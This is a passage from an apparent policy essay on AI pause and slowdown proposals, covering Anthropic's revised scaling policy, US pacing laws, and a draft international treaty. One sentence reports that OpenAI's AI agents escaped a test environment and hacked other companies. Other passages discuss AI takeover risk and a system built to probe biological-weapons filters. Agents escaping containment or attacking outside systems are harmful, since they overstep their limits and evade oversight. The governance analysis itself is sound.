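Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaces the promise with two conditional ones. If there is clear evidence that no competitor is about to build a highly capable model, Anthropic will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that the model is safe. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that its model is safe, Anthropic will also delay to match their precautions. The July edition, which Anthropic still listed as current on 2 December 2026, concedes that the company will often lack the information to know whether either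 condition holds.

Under the naval treaty of 1936, parties had to respect the size limits until someone showed that an outsider had broken them. Under Anthropic's earlier edition, too, the safeguards stood unless a rival's conduct led the company to lower them. Now the company must have evidence about its rivals, whom no one inspects, before any duty to delay applies. Neither condition for delay covers the case that worries people most, in which a careless competitor is close behind. Anthropic argues that stopping alone would then let the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. That could well be right, but it means the promise covers only situations in which the company gives up little by holding back.

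Williams and Freund had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause. They first reacted negatively when it dropped its promise to do so, but concluded that this was better than keeping a promise the company would not honour. On that view, few actual pauses were lost. But they also think that a real pause would have been a credible warning to governments, and that a report admitting high risk is not. They worry that companies that modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's will weaken them without adding anything in return. Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework had included a clause for relaxing safeguards if a rival went without them.

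Some people also felt misled. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, pointed out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise its commitments, but acknowledged that it had been easy to get the impression that the company was, in his words, "binding ourselves to the mast".

Anthropic kept the safeguards it had already built, the officer who runs the policy, the channel for anonymous complaints and the yearly outside check on procedure. The new edition added a public list of nonbinding safety goals on which the company grades itself. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company met one goal in October, almost three months early, by building an automated system to look for ways around its biological weapons filters. The company also remains free to pause when the policy does not require it, and *Anthropic announces six-week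 delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in November it put off its next model by six weeks.

Mengesha's proposal would make such promises harder to abandon. A public authority would keep a registry in which AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies filed plans in advance, stating what would trigger action, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. They could also post bonds, which they would lose if a trigger occurred and they did not act. A company could still refuse to file or file a modest plan, and a new administration could close a registry run by a government agency.

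### Laws for an unfriendly government

The essay that Asterisk published in May 2026 addresses that last problem. It argues that American AI policy relies on the executive branch for expertise, oversight and enforcement, partly because few people expect Congress to act. But the executive may do worse than neglect the job. The essay's example is the Defense Department, which tried to have Anthropic designated a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. A law should therefore work regardless of who is president.

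The essay's first example is whistleblower protection. Existing laws mostly protect workers who report a breach of the law, and little law covers AI, so an engineer who sees a model do something dangerous in testing may have no protected way to raise it. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would cover anyone who reasonably believes there is a substantial and specific danger to public safety. A worker whose employer retaliated would first complain to the Department of Labor. If there were no final decision after 180 days, and the worker had not caused the delay in bad faith, the worker could sue the employer in federal district court. Congress gave people who report corporate fraud a similar route in 2002.

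A hostile department could therefore stall a case for at most six months. The essay concedes that the department could still issue a hasty, badly argued decision on day 179, but it would then have to put its position on record.

Senators of both parties introduced the bill on 15 May 2025. Bill Sponsor's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a legislative tracker's page, shows no later action. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it is enacted first.

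The essay's other design would give technical expertise to people outside the executive branch. Congress had its own source of such expertise, the Office of Technology Assessment, from 1972 until it stopped funding it in 1995. The essay proposes reviving the office or building a modern equivalent, so that members could judge claims about AI without relying on lobbyists or the White House. It also proposes a federally funded network to help state attorneys general, who enforce much of the law that now applies to AI and mostly lack technical staff. The network would be housed at the Federal Trade Commission, which has had its own technologists since 2023.

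The commission seems a poor place to put the network. Trump dismissed its two Democratic members in March 2025, so a network based there would need strong statutory protection to be any safer than the AI Safety Institute was. The essay expects this version to pass only if Democrats hold the presidency and at least one chamber of Congress. Reviving the assessment office, by contrast, has had support from both parties.

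The author acknowledges that dispersing authority would also slow a future government trying to bring in good policy quickly, and that some state experiments will be foolish. The author still prefers dispersal at this early stage, because nobody yet knows what the risks are.

The reporting rules give some idea of how much longer a law can take than an executive order. Biden's order gave companies 90 days to begin reporting. California's governor vetoed a first bill in 2024, and the law that replaced it took effect 26 months after Biden's order. If AI research speeds up sharply, 26 months could cover most of the period that matters. But the federal reporting duty lasted less than a year once it began. Governments can start a practice by order and pass a law while the order is in force. Congress had about 15 months to pass such laws for the institute and the reporting rules, and passed neither.

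### What the surviving parts had

| Part | What happened | What it had behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on training runs | Ended; California took up part | No final rule, few users |
| Reports on computing clusters | Ended | No final rule, few users |
| AI Safety Institute | Survived with a new name and narrower aims | Staff, a small budget, companies that wanted it |
| Rules for agencies' own AI | Rewritten, mostly kept | Two statutes, an officer in each agency |
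| NIST's guides | Kept, with edits ordered | A statute, staff, users, a state law |
| Company safety frameworks | Spread, then became law | Several companies and governments |
| Anthropic's promise to pause | Dropped | One company's word |

A statute helped most where it required the new administration to do something, as with the rules for agencies, but a statute alone was not enough. Congress never repealed the law that created the Office of Technology Assessment, so the office still legally exists, but it has no money or staff. The institute had staff and a budget but no law behind it. It survived, but had to do what the new secretary wanted.

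Users help a policy survive because they complain when it is threatened. The new administration wanted to please the companies that had asked Congress to protect the institute, and the Texas defence gave businesses in a Republican state a stake in a document written on Biden's instructions. The training reports went confidentially to one department, so few outsiders relied on them and hardly anyone was upset when they ended.

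When several bodies adopt the same rule, it is protected only from those who cannot override every version. The US government cannot repeal European law, but the Trump administration has been trying to override state AI laws, partly by attaching conditions to federal infrastructure money, so California's version is less secure than it looks.

Seven cases from one change of government aren't enough to separate these causes. The parts that lasted were also the parts the new administration found useful or harmless, and a president set on closing the institute could have done it whether or not it had a budget. Still, things that already existed and worked were harder to get rid of than promises about future actions, much as in Iran, where the concrete in the Arak reactor outlasted the promise to limit enrichment.

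Until a promise to pause AI development takes effect, nobody is employed to carry it out and it produces nothing that others use. The 2023 edition of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy tried to give the promise some substance by committing the company to plan its finances around a possible pause. A law could do more, and California now requires the largest developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. This makes a published promise to pause enforceable for the first time, but it also gives cautious companies a good reason to leave one out.

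## A slowdown by American companies alone

On 30 November 2026, nine months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January at the earliest. (Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text.) No law required the delay and, by Amodei's account, no incident prompted it. Others want limits on every leading American developer, even if no other country joins in.

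### The proposals

In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked Washington to back international work on technical methods and rules to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. As the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they wanted the means to slow down but were not yet calling for a slowdown. In a comment published beside the letter, one supporter wrote that this would work only internationally and that a bad version could make things worse.

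In September Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down. His follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He outlines a law with five parts: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit and a power to pace development. Under the speed limit, a company that had trained a much stronger model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. For the pacing power, Amodei considered limiting the compute used for AI research, but Johnson reports that Amodei prefers letting the government block training until safeguards are ready.

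Anthropic is trying a 14-day version of the wait on itself. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and it limited its staff's use of one model while it strengthened monitoring.

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, set out four options in *How to pace the US frontier*. The simplest is a temporary stop, in which companies must use all their compute to serve customers, leaving none for training. Another is to reserve at least 70 per cent of compute for customers and 25 per cent for safety research. Auditors would struggle to tell safety research from other research, so companies would have to publish the results and most of the code. A company that used its safety compute to build stronger models would then be sharing the benefit with its rivals.

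Instead of dividing up compute, the government could let companies use AI in their research only if they had trained it at least nine months earlier. The most ambitious option is to cap the risk of existential catastrophe, as estimated by outside assessors, at perhaps 1 per cent per month. The group admits that this is an enormously high risk to allow.

By November it was recommending a simpler rule. Larsen and Dean (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that companies report how they use their compute, that auditors check the reports, and that research on stronger models take no more than 15 per cent of the total.

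### How much time they would buy

The AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The estimate comes from the group's simulation of how AI progress speeds up as AI systems do more of the research. The simulation's inputs are very uncertain, so its results cover a wide range around that median.

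The estimate assumes that Anthropic continues its other research during the six weeks, as it is doing. Its researchers can still improve training methods and existing models, and the January run will presumably benefit from what they learn. Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the delay. Even if the true delay were several times longer than estimated, it would be much less than six weeks.

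*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He was describing what Anthropic gives up relative to its competitors, while Lifland was estimating when dangerous AI arrives. A delay can take away a good part of one company's lead and give everyone else almost no extra time.

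A wait after training slows progress more, because it applies again with each new model. Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the same simulation as Lifland in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and also found modest effects, since researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The two results don't independently confirm each other, because any flaw in the simulation would affect both.

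| Measure | Estimated delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks for fully automated AI research, 4 weeks for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | 37 days for superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months for automated AI research, 3.5 to 5 months for nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
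| 60-day wait | 126 days for superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 15 per cent cap on research compute from January 2027 | About a year for the intelligence explosion | Larsen and Dean |

Lifland's figures for the longer wait generously assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Some critics think the approach is far too timid. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares it to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour.

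### If rivals at home do not follow

Each company might prefer that all of them slow down, but each gains by carrying on while the others stop. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described this problem in July. Parekh's *'All Together Now' in AI* (2026) reports that within a day of Amodei's September call, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed with him. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, had dissented two days earlier. Agreeing is easy until one company has to stop first. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) earlier in September, the lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI had asked the companies to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework".

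If the others carry on, Anthropic's delay gives the world almost no extra time, because the fastest company determines when dangerous capabilities arrive. The remaining benefit is whatever Anthropic did with its six weeks, such as better protecting its models against theft. The company may also have lost some influence. Amodei says its strategy, which he calls a "race to the top", works better for a company in the lead. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practice.

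Rivals will probably copy some practices more readily than others. A rival can let in outside evaluators to attract recruits without falling behind, but if it copies a delay, it gives up some of the progress on which the companies compete.

A law would make the rivals follow, but it would take time. Readers who commented on the AI Futures Project's proposals pointed out that no existing federal statute mentions compute allocation or limits on training. One estimated that it would take four to six years to get from a bill's introduction to an enforceable rule. Another replied that Congress has passed emergency laws within days, as it did after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Congress has moved at both speeds, and how fast it acted here would depend on whether something frightening had just happened.

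### If the measure lapses

Almost any slowdown builds up an overhang, as Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) explain in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. The kind of overhang depends on the slowdown measure.

| Measure | What builds up | What a company can do when it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on training stronger models | Better methods that nobody has used in a large run | Put them all into the next run |
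| Cap on research compute | Chips that are serving customers | Move them back to research |
| Wait before using a new model | A finished model | Put it to work at once |

The overhang from a waiting period is limited to roughly the length of the wait. A company would have about 90 days of stored progress after abandoning a 90-day wait, and three times as much after a nine-month one. The overhang from a compute cap could be larger. In Larsen and Dean's illustration, a company cuts the share of its compute that goes to capabilities research from 64 per cent to 19 per cent, so undoing the cap would more than triple that share. The company would have some reason not to switch all its chips back at once, though, because chips that serve customers earn money.

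Unused methods are harder to contain than unused chips, because other developers can steal them or hear about them while the limit is still in force. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) therefore suggests blocking the use of a new model but letting the training of its successor go ahead. Anthropic's six-week delay, by contrast, lets methods accumulate, though not many in six weeks.

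The timing of the catch-up is the more serious problem. The AI Futures Project concedes that a constant cap on compute gains most of its extra time while models are still fairly weak. It would rather have the time later, when progress is more dangerous and stronger AI could help with safety research. If a cap lapses just as AI starts to automate research, the companies progress slowly at first and then go through the most dangerous period faster than they would have without the cap. They would still have the safety research done in the meantime, and would probably reach each level of capability later than if nobody had slowed down. Larsen and colleagues consider an overhang harmful on balance only if the later speed-up does more damage than the earlier delay prevented.

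*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) proposes combining the two measures to reduce that risk. The cap slows research immediately, while the wait has its largest effect later, when the newest models would otherwise speed up research the most.

### If staff and investment move elsewhere

So far investors have not left. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent when the market opened after the announcement. This is weak evidence of how investors would react to a real slowdown, since they may have judged that a six-week pause would hardly affect sales. A 15 per cent cap might raise revenue at first, because companies would have more compute for customers. But investors who had paid for a company's future models would have more reason to leave.

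Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff into safety and security work, and is now moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. Several prominent safety researchers have broken with the company in recent months, some of them because they think it has pushed the industry towards AI that improves itself. Opponents of a slowdown expect people to leave for the opposite reason.

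Moving staff to monitoring or security resembles what American weapons laboratories did during the test pause, when they used rocket projects to keep their specialists. People who spend a year on this work stay employed and can return to building models, which helps both a company that wants to keep its staff and one that wants to break out of the slowdown.

If researchers leave, the loss is likely to outlast the rule that caused it, because they take their knowledge with them and a new employer outside the limits has no reason to send them back. But they would also need chips, which are much scarcer outside the largest companies. If a slowdown covered only Anthropic, researchers would therefore leave mainly for its American rivals, while a national slowdown would push them to smaller firms or foreign laboratories with less compute.

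### If a foreign developer catches up

Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Gan estimates that a follower six months behind would need about twelve months to catch a leader that had stopped completely. Even a full American stop would therefore not end the American lead at once, and a delay of two or three months would use up much less of it.

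Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that measuring the American lead in months misses the country's main advantage, which is having about nine times as much AI compute as China. As AI systems do more of the research, extra chips increasingly act as extra researchers. A country with nine times the compute could then slow down and still speed up faster than its rival if it had to. The argument is weaker if China pools its chips while American companies keep theirs apart, or if export controls fail, and Parrack considers both objections. In Anthropic's own scenario for 2028, Chinese companies catch up and even overtake America because Washington leaves loopholes in its controls. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that warning, but Parrack's argument does depend on export controls.

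An American slowdown also slows China to some extent. Chinese companies train some of their models on the outputs of stronger American ones, a practice known as distillation, and they could steal American methods too. If there is less to copy, they progress more slowly. This effect should weaken as they catch up, because they will have less to learn by copying.

The AI Futures Project doesn't expect an American slowdown to be enough by itself. In one illustration it supposes that going at full speed carries a 75 per cent chance of an AI takeover, and that the United States could reduce this to around 40 per cent while staying ahead of China. Lifland would pause first, then try very hard to negotiate a deal, and resume only if China seems determined to race, and then as slowly as possible. This at least specifies what to do if China won't stop, which most of the other proposals do not.

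Once China had caught up, Washington could no longer slow down without falling behind. It would know more about how to slow down, and it would still have the evaluators and reporting systems it had built, and perhaps the hotline that the White House set up with China in September for reporting AI incidents.

### The argument that pauses backfire

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, made the best-known case against a pause in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* in September 2023. She argued that researchers learn to make AI safe by working with strong models, so a pause would cut off the feedback they need. She also argued that a realistic pause would leave out some countries, and researchers would move there. Meanwhile, chips would keep improving, so capability would jump suddenly when the pause ended. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, still calls it a blunder to halt and then resume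 in a worse position, but he thinks choosing a speed and adjusting it is different.

According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, the jump at the end of a restriction happens only if the restriction ends suddenly and progress can catch up with where it would have been. A government could avoid the first condition by lifting the limit in stages. The forum post *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?* answers "No". The Soviet nuclear tests of 1961 come close to being an example, although they followed a buildup of prepared explosions rather than a general leap in technology.

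Belrose's point about feedback applies much less to the current proposals than to a complete halt. Under a waiting period, researchers can test the new model as much as they like. Under the nine-month rule, the public could be using a model before the company's own researchers were allowed to use it to build others. One reader of the AI Futures Project's proposal still worried that capabilities would build up without real-world feedback on alignment, the work of making models behave as intended. That seems a fair objection to the nine-month rule, since nobody would see how the newest models behave as AI researchers until the wait ended.

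Conditional pauses are another reply. IFP, a Washington policy institute, would specify in advance which kinds of automated research pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed one, policy would push its resources towards deploying existing AI or towards safety. If the danger never appeared, the measure would impose very little burden. The nine-month rule has no threshold but works in a similar way, because it has little effect unless AI is speeding up research, so people who doubt that it will can accept the rule without giving up much.

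A threshold works only if someone notices when a company crosses it, which was the weak point of Anthropic's first policy. IFP's scheme would need outsiders to do the measuring, and they would need access to internal models before there was any question of a company crossing the threshold.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", which is when an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. The suspicion is reasonable, since Anthropic can afford auditors and risk assessments that a smaller competitor might not, and a slowdown benefits whichever company is ahead.

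Amodei's answer lies in his proposed terms, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. A federal law would set a minimum, and states could go further in most areas. Companies would remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they had complied with the law. A company seeking protection would normally ask for the opposite. The waiting period would also hurt the leading company most, because it would have the strongest new model sitting idle.

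But Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would leave less power to the states. They could regulate matters such as child safety and consumer protection, which fall outside the safety functions that a federal law covers. This implies that federal law would override state law on safety itself. Critics have reason to judge the eventual bill by its text rather than by the November essay.

The government can also abuse such rules. The AI Futures Project notes that a compute cap applies equally to every frontier company, whereas a risk ceiling depends on judgment and could let officials punish a company they dislike. The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic makes this a practical concern. It is a reason to prefer the compute cap, though it is the cruder rule, at least until there are assessors independent of both the companies and the government.

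### What could outlast a lapse

Anthropic has given three outside evaluators what Johnson calls "employee-like access" to its models: SecureBio, the consulting firm Accenture, and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. If the slowdown ended, these evaluators could still tell outsiders how a company was testing its models and whether it was taking new risks. For now their access is voluntary, so a company could restrict it once a finding threatened a training run. Iran allowed inspections only while they suited it, and there is little reason to expect more of a company under pressure. Some of the AI Futures Project's readers pointed out that bank examiners have a legal right of entry. A law giving AI evaluators a right of access would be worth passing even if Congress could not agree on any limit.

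Reporting duties are already harder to withdraw, because California and New York require developers to publish safety frameworks and test results. Neither state's rules cover compute use in the way Larsen and Dean propose. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every kind of slowdown needs reports on compute use, because a company could otherwise do forbidden work on unmonitored chips. After a lapse, frequent enough reports would also let other companies and governments know that a race had resumed, for example if the share of compute going to research jumped from 20 to 60 per cent in one quarter. The reporting rules in Biden's order disappeared partly because few people used the reports, so publishing the figures would help protect new rules.

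Companies have also begun to practise stopping. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had to pause model training in July after its AI agents escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. Lifland values Anthropic's 14-day wait both as practice and for the delay it would bring. annawang proposes a wait that outsiders could check, in which a developer would send an auditor a hash (a short fingerprint of a model's exact weights) and count the days from then. The auditor could release one named version early in an emergency, for example to counter a model that was already causing damage.

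Both companies acted voluntarily. An order from a regulator would raise questions they have not had to answer, such as whether a halted run may continue on a smaller scale, who may hold the saved weights, and what evidence would justify restarting the run. The governments that paused nuclear testing in 1958 never defined what counted as a test.

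## A long international halt

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks, until researchers know how to do it safely. Scher and colleagues think this could take decades. The United States and China would lead the halt and press every other country to join, though the authors accept that neither government wants such a treaty yet.

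### What the draft would limit

The draft bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations. Some well-known models of 2025 exceed that limit, including DeepSeek-V3, which took about three times as much. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, a developer would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site and could use only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. People could keep using existing models but could not train them further with more than 10²³ operations. The authors would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so the draft limits computation instead.

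To enforce these limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. Under the draft, each member would have 120 days to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) and bring it into a declared facility open to inspectors. Owners would keep their chips and could still run existing models on them. Members would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Monitors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre, which is practical because a handful of factories make nearly all of them.

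The draft restricts research too, because better methods let developers train an equally capable model with fewer operations. The restrictions cover more efficient ways to train general-purpose AI, methods for training across small scattered clusters, and designs for better AI chips. Work on narrow uses such as medical diagnosis could continue. The authors say research bans are normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to keep the limits meaningful. Officials would interview researchers and track where they work. The authors estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential.

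### Who inspects and who enforces

A council would govern the halt, starting with two members, the United States and China, each with a veto. Any party could request an inspection of a suspicious site, and the host country would have to open the site within 24 hours of the council's approval. But approval would require consensus, so either power could block an inspection on its own territory. The other would then have to rely on its intelligence services and on whistleblowers, to whom members would offer asylum.

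*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would create a 15-member council that approves inspections by majority vote. Neither Washington nor Beijing could block an inspection alone under this version, which also gives them a reason not to sign it.

Enforcement starts with sanctions and can escalate to cyberattacks or military strikes on data centres. A member could act on its own if it had credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence, and the others would promise not to retaliate. The council would review the action afterwards. The threat is believable against a small country, but carrying it out against the United States or China would mean attacking a nuclear power. It also makes the halt partly fail-deadly, because a breach, or a mistaken report of one, could lead to war. Scher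 and colleagues prefer to state the threat explicitly because they think clear consequences deter better. They also require the attacker to say publicly what would end the action.

### What each stage would leave behind

The draft sketches one possible path in six stages, leading to the full treaty and beyond. The last column of this table is inferred from what governments would have built by each stage.

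| Stage | What governments do | What would remain if the process stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Declare shared aims, promise not to strike first with AI cyberattacks on vital infrastructure, start tracking chips | A norm, national records of chips, early research on verification |
| 2 | Open secure lines between officials, exchange confidential reports on major systems, announce large training runs | Working contacts, a rough map of data centres |
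| 3 | Negotiate limits and test ways to check how chips are used | Tested methods, trained inspectors, a nearly finished text |
| 4 | Apply the full agreement | A detailed register and chips gathered in known places |
| 5 | Use the time to solve safety and social problems | Safety research, sturdier infrastructure, and the largest overhang |
| 6 | Resume development under safeguards | Whatever joint oversight the restart requires |

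A process that stopped in the first two stages would have few downsides and would leave something useful. The hotline the White House set up with China in September 2026 already covers a small part of stage two. Stage three is riskier, because companies would know limits were coming and could hurry to finish large training runs, much as the nuclear powers rushed to test in the autumn of 1958.

The process may well stall around there. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London research institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to its models and training processes, and that the United States sees no reason to restrict its own industry by treaty. Stage two doesn't require either government to give way on these points, but stage three does.

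If the halt collapsed after stage four, the register would help both sides. Rivals would know roughly how many chips each other had and where they were. Gathering chips in a few places also makes them easier for an enemy to disable. But a government that wanted to break out would know exactly where to find every chip in its own country.

### Leaving with the chips

A member could withdraw with 12 months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. During that year it would have to hand over its large clusters and its chip-making equipment, or make them permanently unusable. After it left, the other members could still use force to stop it from building superintelligence.

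The authors found no earlier treaty that requires this much of a departing member, and they admit that the requirement would be hard to enforce. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the sanctions that followed did not stop its weapons programme. A government that left the halt would probably do so to build more advanced AI, so it would want to keep its chips. The other members would then have to attack it, race to build advanced AI themselves, or accept the risk.

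The authors mention stronger measures that they left out. The two powers could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's clusters, or build chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing a licence. The two powers could also keep the main clusters in third countries, which could seize them. These measures would work better than a promise to surrender chips, because they do not need the withdrawing government to cooperate. But a country that ran hospitals and banks on those clusters would give its rival a powerful weapon.

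Scher and colleagues also concede that keeping the chips may make breakout too quick. If governments destroyed the chips and the factories, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, but everyone would lose today's AI. They chose to keep the chips and rely on monitoring.

### Chips that nobody registered

The danger from a hidden cluster depends on its size. The draft gives how hard each cluster would be to find and how long it would need to reach the banned level of 10²⁴ operations. The last column scales those times up to 10²⁶ operations, the level at which California's reporting law begins to apply.

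| Cluster size in H100s | Difficulty of finding it | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy | About 3 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 1.2 days | 4 months |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100 | Getting difficult | 4 months | 32 years |

A cluster of 1,000 chips could therefore break the rule within two weeks, but with current methods it would need years to train a model as large as the largest American ones. Clusters of a few thousand chips are the most worrying, because they might go undetected and could still finish a very large training run in about a year.

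Officials would register the largest clusters on the first day, those above 1,000 chips by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the rest within two years. This would secure most of the world's chips quickly, because a few large sites hold most of them. The proposal acknowledges that a gradual process also gives states time to hide chips. Sales records would help inspectors find hidden chips, but smuggled chips don't appear in those records, and by the proposal's estimate smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

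If the halt failed in this way, the register could do harm, because governments that trusted its false count would have relaxed their own intelligence work and would discover the breach late.

### When the same limit allows more

Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability has fallen by about two-thirds each year. If the research ban failed and this trend continued, a training run at the legal limit would after two years produce a model that had once required nine times as much computation, and after four years one that had required 81 times as much. An unregistered cluster of 16 chips would at first need two years to train a model with 10²⁴ operations, but after four years of such progress it could train an equally capable one in nine days.

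Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven on its own. A completely different approach to AI might need so little computing power that chip limits would hardly affect it. The draft acknowledges that a few people with ordinary computers could work on such approaches without anyone noticing. Eventually, monitors would have to watch home computers, which the draft describes as morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

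The draft lets the head of the treaty's technical body tighten the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless both council members agree to keep it. So if the two powers stopped agreeing, the limits would formally remain but would allow more capable models every year.

The draft's timing is also a problem. In August 2025 the authors thought it was enough to control training, because existing models could not do much to speed up the creation of superintelligence. By late 2026 American companies were arguing about how long to wait before using their newest models to build the next ones. A halt that began now would probably also have to control what existing models do, which the authors say would require more intrusive checks and might not be possible.

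### Losing interest

A halt that lasts decades has to survive many changes of government. The draft makes it hard to weaken, because any change needs the consent of both council members, and it provides for a review conference every three years. But a government that has lost interest doesn't need to amend anything. The council members pay for the regular budget, so either of the two could cripple the inspections by withholding its share. (The version with 15 council members spreads the cost over all parties.)

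A successful halt could lose support. If nothing terrible happened for ten years, people would reasonably ask whether the danger had been real, while the lost benefits of better AI would be obvious. American readiness to resume atmospheric nuclear tests faded within about a decade. Leaders might also wonder whether to cancel the halt and build superintelligence themselves, for fear that someone else was doing so in secret.

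If a long halt collapsed, the world would know more about AI safety than it otherwise would have, provided that governments had funded the research. The halt could also leave an enormous compute overhang. If the world's AI compute doubled every six months during the halt, there would be 16 times as much after two years.

### How to end a halt on purpose

Scher and colleagues would lift their restrictions after years of successful research on making AI systems behave as intended. They also suggest other conditions, but leave the details open. Finke examines when to lift such restrictions and finds little help in existing treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, missile defence, climate and the ozone layer. None of them sets criteria for ending the treaty because it has achieved its purpose. They mostly cover how a state can leave when the purpose has not been achieved.

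Finke assumes that China and the NATO countries agree on a limit on training compute, that some countries stay outside, and that members cannot shut down each other's chips. Members would then comply mainly to protect their reputations. A condition for relaxing the limit should above all track the real danger, even when companies try to meet the condition without making AI safer. It should also leave governments enough freedom that they don't prefer to cheat. Ideally, it would be easy to check and have worked before.

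These aims conflict. An end date is easy to check, but it isn't tied to the level of danger, and developers would spend the last months preparing to expand. A council of experts could judge the danger better, but governments might disagree with its verdict. If the limits could be lifted only in the absence of AI accidents, anyone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an accident.

Finke therefore recommends postponing the choice. The limits would apply for five years while a new organisation worked out the conditions for relaxing them. The conditions would have to cover catastrophic misuse, severe social disruption and AI systems that escape human control, and the parties would have to accept them. If the parties could not agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. The ozone treaties are a partial model, because governments agreed in 1985 to study the problem and decided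 on the measures later. AI moves much faster than ozone depletion, so Finke would impose the limits immediately and leave only the conditions for later.

The weak point is that the halt ends by default after five years. An extension needs agreement, so a government that wants the halt to end can refuse.

Finke also recommends letting members leave with four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. For example, an outsider that was far behind might suddenly obtain enough chips for a training run at the legal limit and begin to build a data centre. Members should then be able to leave in time to stay ahead. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so the notice should be no longer than that. About 28 per cent of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study had notice periods of four months or less. If no outsider could build frontier AI,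 Finke would include no withdrawal clause, partly because of the relative success of the Washington naval treaty, which nobody could leave in its first decade.

The draft's 12-month notice period protects the other members from a state that leaves by giving them time to remove its chips, while Finke's four-month period protects the leaving state from outsiders. A halt that included every country with many chips would have more use for the longer period. Neither period helps against a member that cheats without giving notice.

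### How long the others would have

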